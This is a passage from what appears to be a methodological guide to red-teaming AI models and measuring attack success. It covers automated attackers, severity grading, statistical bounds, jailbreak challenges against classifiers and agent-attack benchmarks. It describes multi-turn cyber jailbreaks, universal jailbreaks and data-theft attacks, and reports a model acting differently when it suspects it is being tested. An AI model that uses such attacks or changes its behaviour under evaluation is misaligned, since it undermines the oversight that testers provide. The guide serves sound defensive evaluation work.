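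AI attackers should do most of the repetitive work. Once a tester finds a promising attack on the chat product, an automated attacker can try hundreds of variations overnight, including on other surfaces. In the morning, someone checks whether the apparent successes are real and reviews the sessions where the attack nearly worked. This leaves testers more time for surfaces the software can't reach yet and for languages in which its attacks are clumsy.

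Model B's developer should run at least two automated attackers. Engineers can train the model on attacks from one, but they should never see attacks from the other, which the team saves for the retest of the final version. Ideally, the second attacker would come from another company or use a different family of models. The team should record which attacker produced each result.

Specialists would save the most time under this arrangement. In Model B's exercise, the invited biologist ran out of time before anyone had tested requests about biological weapons through the agent. If an automated attacker had written the attacks and a grader had first filtered out those that clearly failed, the biologist could have judged only the few answers that looked dangerous, and the team might have tested these requests through the agent before release.

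## Scoring attacks and comparing one release with the next

After sixteen days of attacks, Model B's team has thousands of transcripts. Graders have to use them to identify problems that engineers can fix and to calculate success rates that managers can compare with the last release. Both tasks depend on the definition of a successful attack, which the team should have settled before the first attack so that graders can't adjust it to fit what they find.

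### From transcript to finding

Suppose a tester wants the chat product to help attack a particular company's network. The tester spreads the request over six messages, most of which ask for a small piece of code, and names the company in the last one. The model refuses two messages and answers four.

In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how their company, Scale, grades such a conversation. A grader first reads only the tester's messages and scores how harmful the request is. The replies are hidden at first because a request looks more malicious when the reply is dangerous than when the reply is harmless. The grader then reads the replies and scores how much closer they bring the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. A user who gets working code only has to find a target, for example, while one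 who gets an explanation also has to write the code.

Scale scores the conversation as a whole, so four partial answers that together make a working tool count as a working tool, despite the two refusals. The two scores together determine the severity, from P0 (critical) through P1 (high) to P2 (medium). A working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target, as this tester did.

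The team can't record a finding until someone reproduces the failure. A second tester repeats the attack's six messages in 20 new sessions, on the same version with the same settings. If the attack works in six of those sessions, the team records "6 of 20", which also gives engineers a baseline for testing their fix. If it never works again, the team should keep the transcript and mark it as unreproduced, because a failure that occurs once in 100 tries has about an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 reruns.

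A second grader then scores the transcript without seeing the first grader's scores. If the two disagree, they compare their reasons with the written definition. If they still can't agree, a subject expert decides. All the scores stay in the record. If the disagreement reveals a gap in the definition, the lead should amend it, and the graders should rescore every transcript the change affects, including those they had marked as failed attacks.

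### Grading severity

Anthropic has drafted a more detailed severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. The four scores are added to set the level, except that a jailbreak that gives an attacker no advantage over existing tools is level 0 regardless of its other scores.

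Reviewers may raise the level afterwards, for instance if engineers have no quick fix, but they may not lower it. This rule would suit an internal red team, since most of the pressure on its graders comes from people who want a lower grade.

Scores that depend on what existing tools can do are hard to compare between releases. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score 0. Scoring against current tools helps a team decide what to fix today, but it also means that the number of severe findings can fall from one release to the next just because public tools have improved. The team should regrade the old findings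 against current tools before it compares the totals.

### Eleven successes or two

In Anthropic's cyber comparison between Anvil and outside experts, the experts' success rate depended heavily on how success was defined. The experts tested 22 of the 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11, a rate of 50%. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic then checked the attack records and found that in nine of the 11 the experts had used helper models, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run attack code. Anthropic's definition required the protected model to complete every step itself, so only the other two counted, a rate of 9%.

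Anthropic's definition is reasonable for testing one model's safeguards, because an attack may reveal little about them if another model wrote the dangerous code. But real attackers can also use a second model as a helper. If the protected model supplied the one step that the helper couldn't complete, its safeguards failed in a way that matters. A grader could check this by giving the helper the same task alone, since the protected model added little if the helper succeeds without it.

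The strict definition also favoured Anthropic's own system in a test that Anthropic ran, so it matters that both counts are public. Model B's team should record borderline cases under both readings. Similar disputes occur after release. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. Outsiders can't settle a dispute like this unless the developer has published its definition of a jailbreak.

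### Refusing legitimate requests

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. This problem is especially clear in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same tools as attackers. For example, security staff use port scanners to find open ports on a network so they can close them before a criminal finds them.

Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They write four versions of a topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Grading the request separately makes this possible, because a grader who sees only the reply can't tell a good refusal from a bad one.

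They also argue that unnecessary refusals do little to stop attackers, who can turn to a more permissive model. In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. One model with public weights gave a usable offensive answer to 44% of them, while the two best closed models did so for under 1%. The argument is strong for a request such as writing a port scanner, but much weaker for a task that only the most capable closed models can do.

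A new release may have a lower attack success rate partly because it blocks more legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype filter that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version was similarly robust in synthetic tests, with only a 0.38% increase in refusals. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened its "safety margin", the band of mostly harmless requests that its filters block as a precaution. Model B's team should send the same legitimate requests to the old and new versions and report both refusal rates next to the attack results.

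### Per attempt and per target

The attack success rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The rate per target is the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeded, where a target may be a harmful request, a task or a scenario. Suppose testers try each of ten requests 50 times and succeed ten times in all, so the rate per attempt is 2%. If all ten successes came from one request, the rate per target is 10%, but if each request succeeded once, it is 100%. This difference is one reason why GPT-Red's figures of 84% and 0.05% do not show a fall in the attack success rate.

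If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent p = 2% chance of success and an attacker makes k = 50 attempts, the probability that all 50 fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed if those attempts share a cause of success or failure. When one request accounts for all ten successes, the other nine may be impossible, in which case another 50 tries at them would all fail. The formula understates the chance if an attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts become more likely to succeed.

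Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's safety tests, includes figures from its red-teaming competitions that don't fit the simple formula. In one set, covering 26 models, testers broke a model in 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts (2.8%), but only 1,179 of the 4,508 testers (26%) had any success. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance, someone who made just 50 attempts would have about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once. Either most participants made very few attempts, or the successes were concentrated among skilled testers and weaker models. A developer that published only the 2.8% would hide how much a skilled attacker can do.

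Even exact counts can leave the rate of harmful responses unclear. Kaur examined Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. The model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

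### What 300 failures rule out

The 300 failed attempts at data theft on Model B's final version limit how high the true success rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is p, all n independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts this gives 0.99%. The "rule of three" approximates this by dividing three by the number of attempts, which gives 1%.

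But the number of independent attempts may be far below 300. The table shows three ways the team could have reached that total.

| How the team made the attempts | Independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated attempts | 300 | 1.0% per attempt |
| 30 separate sessions of ten messages, each message shaped by the last reply | 30 | 9.5% per session |
| 15 ideas in 20 versions each, which always succeed or fail together | 15 | 18% per idea |

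Versions of one idea usually behave similarly but not identically. The standard correction that Kaur describes divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per idea and ρ measures how closely their outcomes agree, from 0 to 1. With 20 versions and a ρ of only 0.1, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 103 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 3%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends publishing the ordinary bound alongside one from a statistical model that accounts for the grouping.

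The bound also applies only to attacks like those the team tried, so a bound calculated from 300 emails in English doesn't cover the success rate of attacks in Hindi. Kinds of failure that nobody tried to produce need a separate estimate.

A few good attempts can be more informative than many weak ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails on a new model, the odds that the model is safe are multiplied by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. The 90% figure comes from running the campaign on a model with known weaknesses, a result that Kaur says laboratories almost never report.

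### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

An unsuccessful attack can still show how close the model came to giving a harmful answer, because models don't always answer the same request the same way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this to predict failures that had not appeared in a small test. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

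The largest of these probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in the small test. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, these scores form a roughly straight line, which can be extended to forecast how dangerous the worst query would be in a much larger set.

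In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the probability that the worst of 90,000 would elicit such information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across a wider range of test sizes and models. The method underestimated this probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

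An error of up to tenfold is large, but a count of zero successes gives no forecast. Suppose two versions of Model B both resist 300 attempts, but the worst prompt succeeds once in 200 tries on one and once in a million on the other. The first is likely to fail much sooner in public use, and only repeated sampling would reveal the difference.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Real attackers do adapt, so a low forecast is weak evidence about how often they will succeed. The forecast also depends heavily on which queries are in the small test, because the line is fitted to only ten points. In most of the experiments, harm meant one specific sentence or keyword, which is easier to measure than a useful set of instructions. Model B's team could use the method to choose which failed attacks deserve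 more work, but it shouldn't publish a forecast as the model's failure rate.

### When graders make mistakes

Small grading errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of 1,000 attempts truly succeed, and a grader recognises 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 2% of failed attempts. The grader finds nine of the ten real successes and adds about 20 false ones, so the observed rate is about 2.9%. In general,

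observed rate = d × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true rate, d the share of real successes that the grader detects and f the share of failures wrongly flagged. If engineers then halve the true rate to 0.5%, the observed rate falls only to 2.4%. If they eliminate the weakness completely, it is still 2%.

A person can recheck all 29 reported successes in an afternoon and remove most of the false ones. Finding the real success that the grader missed is much harder, since it is one transcript among 971. To estimate how often the grader misses a success, the team can plant known successes among the transcripts and count how many it catches. If it caught 90% of them, the upper bound for the 300 failed attempts would rise from 1% to about 1.1%.

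If the team knows both error rates, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate as (observed − f) / (d − f). But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. With an observed rate of 2.9%, a false-alarm rate of 2% implies a true rate of about 1%, while a false-alarm rate of 2.5% implies about 0.4%.

Grading errors can also make two equally safe models look different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on both models and the grader judges 80% of responses correctly on each. The grader misses more successes on one model and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. In practice, one research team found that its automated graders often marked a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. A developer should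 therefore check its grader separately on each release, because a new model may refuse in a new style.

### Comparing two releases

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, most of whose authors work at Microsoft Research, argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid. Its two conditions for a meaningful comparison are that both rates describe the same kind of quantity and that the tests measure that quantity accurately.

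Its main example of the first problem is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an older method. The new method got 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for grading, while the older method got a single answer. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives about a 98% chance of at least one success. In the paper's own experiment with an older open model, plain requests repeated 50 times succeeded at least once in 83% of cases. The best specialised method in another study had reached 88%, though with a different grader.

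The requests themselves can cause the second problem. In a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, the researchers found ordinary questions, such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if the model answered it. A model that answers such questions looks unsafe, and a later release that refuses them looks like an improvement.

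For a fair comparison, Model B's team has to hold the following fixed:

- the harmful requests, the instructions to attackers and the attackers' time or computing budget
- the number of attempts per target, and the rule for combining them into one result
- the surface, connected tools and model settings
- the definition of success and the graders

The team needs to decide separately which safeguards to include in the comparison. To find out whether the new product is safer, it should test each version with the safeguards that version's customers get. To find out whether the model itself has improved, it should test both versions with the same filters, or with none.

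Engineers may have trained the new model on the old attacks, so the team should keep the previous release available, develop some new attacks against each version, and run all of them on both versions. Graders should receive the transcripts in mixed order without knowing which version produced them.

Changing the graders between releases can make their scores incomparable. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used three AI judges and a majority vote. The same researchers' follow-up, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1, used five judges and required four to agree. If each judge independently recognised 80% of real successes, the first panel would accept about 90% of them and the second about 74%, so a new model graded only by the second panel would look safer even if it were not. The researchers avoided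 this by having the new panel judge the apparent successes for all three models, although this couldn't recover successes that the first round of grading had missed.

A fair comparison between releases may apply only to a narrow set of tasks. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated cybersecurity attacks succeeded 56.6% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.4% on Fable 5. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back whenever the model blocked it. The tenfold drop is strong evidence of progress on those tasks, but Anthropic described them as mostly simple and unrepresentative of real cyber use, so the ratio may be quite different for serious attacks.

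Teams can also compare how much work an attack takes. 凤凰网 describes how Anthropic tested successive versions of the filters that stop its models from revealing hidden reasoning. The share of stored attacks that the filters missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. When Anvil could adapt its attacks, the number of requests it needed to get a substantial leak in half its sessions rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5, and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1. An attacker that adapts can therefore still get substantial leaks with about three times as many requests, even though the filters now stop almost all the stored attacks.

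The attack success rate in real traffic also fell, from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. This supports the test results, although Anthropic made other improvements at the same time and doesn't attribute the whole fall to its work with Anvil.

Even with everything else held fixed, small samples can't show small improvements. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose the release before Model B failed three times in 300 independent attempts at data theft, and Model B failed in none of 300. If the two versions were equally vulnerable and three of the 600 attempts succeeded, all three successes would be against the older version about 12% of the time. The team should publish "3 of 300" and "0 of 300" and say that the difference could be due to chance.

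## Estimating what the exercise did not find

Even carefully counted results cover only the attacks that testers tried. After the launch, many more people will attack Model B, for longer and with ideas the testers never had. Before the launch, the developer can estimate only some of what the exercise missed.

### Three kinds of gap

Testers attacked 14 of the 20 combinations in Model B's scope table and did not test the other six. Within the 14, they may have missed failures that a better attack would have exposed. The model may also fail in ways that nobody thought to include in the table.

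| Gap | What the team can work out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Untested combinations | Which ones they are | How often attacks on them would succeed |
| Missed failures in tested combinations | A limit on how often similar attacks succeed, and sometimes a rough number of failures left | How well unfamiliar attacks would do |
| Kinds of failure nobody listed | How often earlier releases failed in unlisted ways | How many such kinds exist |

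Untested combinations are the easiest gap to describe and often the easiest to reduce. Attacking each of the six for a day would show whether any of them fails easily, which testers can't calculate from the results for the other 14.

Statistics are most useful for estimating missed failures, as long as the failures aren't too rare. Kaur considers a developer that claims to have halved a model's failure rate. If the old rate was below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds that the claim is true. For harms that rare, Kaur wants developers to rely on evidence other than larger benchmarks.

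### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tested its prototype Constitutional Classifiers filter in a bug bounty, where 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past it. None of them found a universal jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, which was the requirement for the full prize.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge on a later version. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's jailbreak to be borderline universal, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and rework the jailbreak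 for some of the other questions.

| | Bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype that refused too many harmless requests | Later version with far fewer needless refusals |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |

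Participants in the public challenge also had an automated grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the answer's instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

With so many differences, the challenge doesn't prove that the prototype had a universal jailbreak too. But the bounty is also weak evidence that the prototype was any stronger. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, as they did in the challenge, 3,000 hours of work will produce none about 44% of the time. This figure is rough because the rate is estimated from one success, but the two results could easily have come from equally vulnerable systems.

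The challenge also shows how much a null result can depend on when testing stops. If Anthropic had ended the challenge after five days, it would have had a second null result. The company had warned from the start that its classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak, and it published the successful attack three days after the challenge ended.

Grading errors can hide a tester's success. Anthropic's automated grader refused to judge about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most users resubmitted their answers, but an automated attacker might have recorded a failure and moved on.

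Anthropic's comparison of its automated attacker, Anvil, with bounty participants is cleaner because the questions and classifiers stayed the same and only the attacker changed. Participants in one bounty found no jailbreak for four of the eight biology questions, but Anvil found one for each of the eight. The participants' failures therefore reflected their own limits more than the strength of the safeguards.

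What testers find also depends on their access. Anthropic found that government testers discovered more sophisticated weaknesses when they had deeper access, including access to unprotected versions of the model. Comparing a protected model with an unprotected one can show a tester which part of a request the safeguard reacts to. The 300 failed attempts on Model B came from testers who had only the access an outsider would have to the email assistant, and someone who knew how its safeguards worked might have needed far fewer attempts to succeed.

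### Comparing what two teams found

Ecologists often need to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. Suppose one of them catches 48 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. A second catch of 36 fish includes 30 with marks. If five sixths of the second catch have marks, then probably about five sixths of all the fish in the pond do, so the pond holds about 57.6 fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is

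N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes software researchers using the same method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for applying the method to incomplete logs of what AI agents did.

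Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with human testers provides suitable numbers. According to 凤凰网, researchers took samples of both sides' attack records, and Claude sorted the strategies into 54 kinds. Both sides used 30 of them, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. People therefore used 48 kinds in total and Anvil used 36, which gives

48 × 36 / 30 = 57.6

An estimated three or four kinds of strategy exist that neither side used. The figure of 57.6 is illustrative, calculated here from the counts in 凤凰网, which gives no such estimate. A common correction for small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 57.5.

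This estimate is probably too low, because the formula assumes the two sides searched independently. Anvil uses a model that learned from human writing, and researchers could give it opening strategies, so it probably tends to look where people look. Some strategies are also easier for anyone to think of. Both effects increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate.

Shared blind spots are the extreme case. If there were 20 more kinds of strategy that neither side would ever try, perhaps because they take months or need knowledge that neither has, the true total would be at least 74. The formula would still give 57.6, because none of the 20 would appear in either catch.

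The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes a study that searched for citations in two ways, by label and by name. Authors generally cite by one or the other, so only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name. This small overlap inflated the estimated total. A red-team lead would create the same problem by telling a second team to avoid everything the first had tried.

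Sorting strategies into kinds also makes the estimate uncertain, because strategies, unlike marked fish, carry nothing to show which ones are the same. If Claude counted five strategies twice, once in the version people used and once in Anvil's, merging them would give 35 shared kinds out of 49, and the estimated number of unseen kinds would fall from nearly four to less than one. If Claude instead merged five pairs of strategies that were really different, the corrected estimate would be about ten unseen kinds. Claude saw only samples, so some of the missing kinds may be in records that Anthropic already has.

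The 57.6 is an estimate of the number of attack strategies, not of weaknesses or harms. One of the three or four unseen strategies could be more effective than any that were found. The strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only people used, so a strategy that one side missed was not necessarily weak.

Model B's developer could plan for this kind of estimate by having two teams attack the email assistant without sharing notes. If they find 12 and 10 failures, with six on both lists, the formula gives 20 failures in total, of which the teams have found 16. If only one failure is on both lists, the formula gives 120 and the corrected version 70.5. Neither figure would be reliable, but such a small overlap would clearly suggest that many failures remain. The method can't help with a null result, because there are no failures to compare.

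### Testing the testers

Another way to estimate what testers miss is to give them targets where someone else can check the outcome. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers, whereas most security benchmarks for agents compare the agents. It uses ten working applications, including an email assistant, a trading agent and an online shop, and 46 scenarios, each with a specific goal such as making the shop's agent email customer data to an outsider.

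Four automated red-teaming services, PyRIT, Dreadnode, Promptfoo and DeepTeam, each attacked every scenario three times. A separate program checked what had happened, for example by searching the outgoing mail for real customer data, so a run didn't count as a success if the agent only claimed to have sent the data. Each service succeeded in between 21.0% and 25.4% of its runs. At least one run succeeded in 18 of the 46 scenarios.

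Nobody has shown that the attacker's goal is achievable in every scenario, so it would be wrong to say that the services missed the other 28. The agent may be secure against any attack of this kind in some of them, while in others the services may have been too weak, since they could send at most ten messages in a direct attack and plant only one piece of text in an indirect one. Zhou and colleagues interpret such a result as a failure to demonstrate the attack, not as evidence that the agent is secure.

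The 18 successes are more informative about what testers miss, because each one proves that a weakness exists. PyRIT and Dreadnode each found 15 of them, Promptfoo found 14 and DeepTeam found 12. A developer that used only DeepTeam would therefore have missed at least a third of the weaknesses that these four tools could find. A single run can also miss a weakness. In a test of whether a coding agent would reveal credentials, every service succeeded at least once in three runs, but none succeeded every time.

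GreyZone also provides a small check on capture-recapture. PyRIT and Dreadnode each found 15 scenarios, 13 of which were the same, so the formula estimates a total of 15 × 15 / 13, or about 17.3. The four services together found 18, so the estimate was too low even without counting anything a fifth tool or a human tester might have found.

Model B's developer could measure what its own team misses by planting weaknesses. Engineers would build a copy of the email assistant with ten flaws they had shown to be exploitable, and give it to testers who didn't know what the flaws were. Suppose the testers find seven of the ten, along with 14 failures that nobody planted. If they find real failures as easily as planted ones, the 14 are about 70% of the real total, so roughly six remain undiscovered.

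Ten planted flaws give only a rough estimate. Finding seven of ten is compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%, which would put the total number of real flaws between 15 and 40. Engineers are also likely to plant flaws they already understand, which testers may find more easily than real ones. But planted flaws can be used to estimate the testers' detection rate even when they find no real flaws, which capture-recapture can't do.

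### When new findings stop coming

A team can also plot the number of distinct failures against the effort spent. This is called a discovery curve. It usually rises steeply while testers find the obvious failures and flattens as they repeat themselves. Testers often treat a flat curve as a sign that they are nearly finished. In GreyZone, adding the services one at a time gives a curve that looks like this:

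| Services used | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|
| PyRIT | 15 |
| PyRIT and Dreadnode | 17 |
| PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo | 18 |
| All four | 18 |

A standard statistical rule estimates the chance that the next success will be in a new scenario by dividing the number of scenarios with exactly one success by the total number of successes. The four services had 134 successes, and four scenarios had only one each, so about 3% of further successes would be in a new scenario. More runs of the same four services would therefore add little.

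The applications may still have many weaknesses. All the services used GPT models to write their attacks, partly because some newer models might have refused, and they worked under the same limits on messages. They may therefore have run out of new attacks at the same point. An attacker with a different model or a hundred messages could find weaknesses they missed.

Anthropic's public challenge shows that a curve can look flat shortly before it rises. The number of people who had passed all eight questions stayed at zero for five days, then rose to four over the next two days. Plotting progress on the earlier questions as well would have given more warning, because participants had been advancing through them.

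A rising curve is easier to interpret than a flat one. If Model B's testers are still finding two new failures a day when the attack period ends, more failures almost certainly remain, and the person who signs off the release should know. If the curve has been flat for four days, the lead should change something, such as the tester, the brief or the automated attacker, before drawing a conclusion. If the curve then rises again, it had flattened because the testers ran out of ideas. If it stays flat through several such changes, that is better evidence that few failures remain, though only of the kinds that at least one of these attackers would look for.

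The horizontal axis should show hours of work or number of attempts, not dates, because a curve plotted by date can flatten when two testers are ill. The team should also mark the days when engineers changed the model, because a fix can stop a family of attacks and make it look as if the testers had run out of new ones.

### Failures outside the list

None of these methods can count kinds of failure that nobody listed. Capture-recapture works only for failures that testers would recognise, and planted flaws are ones that somebody has already thought of. A coverage score can hide this gap. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines coverage as the number of its six threat categories in which the attacks had an effect, so an attacker could score six out of six without testing for any threat outside those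 categories.

Comparing past complaints with the scope table can give a partial estimate of what the exercise missed. Suppose 12 of 40 serious complaints about the previous model fell outside that model's table. If the new table is about as complete as the old one, perhaps 30% of serious complaints will again fall outside it. The new table may be more complete, though, since the developer would presumably have added the 12 to it. The estimate also covers only harms that people notice and report. It would be least reliable for a product with new abilities, such as a developer's first agent, because past complaints would provide little evidence of what could go wrong.

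Testers can look for failures that their list of attacks would miss by starting from ordinary use. In research from its fellows programme, Anthropic describes a method called abstractive red-teaming, which searches for categories of everyday request that reliably lead a model to misbehave. A category has to be general enough to occur in real use but specific enough to trigger the problem. The method found failures that a tester imitating a criminal would probably miss. Across seven models, harmless questions produced enthusiastic recommendations for illegal contraband, sexist names for courses and predictions of doom from AI.

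The method still needs a definition of misbehaviour, which in this case came from 12 principles about a model's character. Broad principles cover more unexpected failures than a list of specific harms does, but the method would miss a failure that broke none of the 12. For the same reason, Model B's lead could reserve one or two of the 16 attack days for testers to use the product normally and write down anything that bothers them, whether or not it fits the table.

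### When the model notices the test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same in a test as it does with customers. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, and the testers would miss failures that customers would see.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, measured how often Muse Spark's written reasoning showed any hint of suspicion that its behaviour was being tested. Another AI model read the reasoning and flagged these hints. The report's summary gives rates of 19.8% for samples from publicly available benchmarks and 2.0% for samples from Meta's internal tests. A later section gives 17.6% and 1.0%, and doesn't explain the difference. The lower pair is better supported because it is close to the simple averages of the detailed results. Both pairs show a large gap between public and internal tests.

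Meta says the gap may exist because the model's training data included information about the public benchmarks, or because the internal scenarios seemed more realistic. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found more awareness of testing in Muse Spark than in any model it had examined before. The model sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning. These results apply to the first Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers its successor.

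A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Meta compared samples in which Muse Spark voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't, and found statistically significant differences in three evaluations. One of these used questions about missing images. The model made up an answer in 14% of the samples where it voiced suspicion and in 32% of the others. It voiced suspicion in only 7% of samples, so if suspicion caused the whole difference, it would have lowered the measured rate by about one percentage point. Suspicion may have caused none of the difference, since some questions may be both easier to recognise as tests and easier to answer well. Meta describes the analysis as preliminary, and reports no evidence of such awareness in its tests of dangerous capabilities.

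The measured rates are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Some of the flagged reasoning may also be harmless. In one sample, Muse Spark called a message a classic red-teaming jailbreak and decided not to comply. A model should refuse such a message from anyone, so recognising the attack isn't a problem unless the model would help a real criminal who made the same request.

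The more often the model recognises the test, the more this would weaken a null result. Suppose Model B always resists when it recognises the fake inbox, so that only the other attempts are evidence of how it treats real mail. If it recognised the inbox in 19.8% of the 300 attempts at data theft, about 241 informative attempts would remain, and the upper bound on the success rate would rise only from 1.0% to 1.2%. If it recognised the inbox in 90% of them, the bound would be 9.5%. If a single clue, such as an odd address in every message, let the model recognise the inbox every time, the 300 failures would be no evidence of how it treats real mail.

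More attempts wouldn't solve that last problem. As Kaur points out, if a model infers that it is in a test and settles on one strategy, every later answer depends on that decision, so a larger test adds little. The team should first make the test more realistic. It could give another AI model an even, shuffled mix of records from the fake inbox and records from staff who had agreed to share theirs, and ask which came from a test. If that model is right much more than half the time, Model B can probably tell the difference too, and the engineers should find out which details revealed that the inbox was fake before anyone makes another 300 attempts.

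## Turning findings into fixes and a release decision

Model B's engineers have seven days to fix what the testers found. Most of the fixes are small, but one critical finding could delay the launch. The six-message request for help attacking a named company's network worked on the chat product in six of 20 new sessions.

### From triage to closure

Triage isn't complete until the finding has an owner and a deadline. The owner should be one named engineer who can change the part that failed, because a finding assigned to a whole team tends to wait until someone is free. A critical finding needs a fix before engineers deliver the release candidate, ten days before launch. Only the person who signs off the release should be able to extend that deadline, because each extra day leaves one day less for retesting.

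Before choosing a fix, the owner and a tester should look for the same weakness elsewhere, though such searches can easily miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cybersecurity tests in which the company's models had reached real systems. The first scan missed some transcripts in which models had internet access, and staff found a fourth incident only while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

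Model B's team can do a smaller search in an afternoon. When the tester sends the same six messages to the agent with tools, the attack works in nine of 20 sessions. This is more serious than the original failure because the agent can run the code as well as write it. The team adds the result to the existing record so nobody closes the finding after fixing only the chat product.

A temporary measure can reduce the danger while engineers work on a lasting fix. In 2024, Anthropic outlined a plan for new jailbreaks in which staff would patch the weakness, or adjust the model's prompting if no patch was ready, and then quickly retrain and retest the classifiers. The record should list temporary measures separately from lasting fixes, because an extra instruction to the model might stop the attack for a week and make the finding look closed.

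A tester, rather than the engineer who made the fix, should retest the finding and mark it as fixed, reduced or unrepaired. Unless it is fixed, the record also needs a statement of residual risk covering which attacks still work, on which version, how often and after how much effort. Someone with the authority to accept that risk then signs the statement and sets a date to review it.

### What each fix can break

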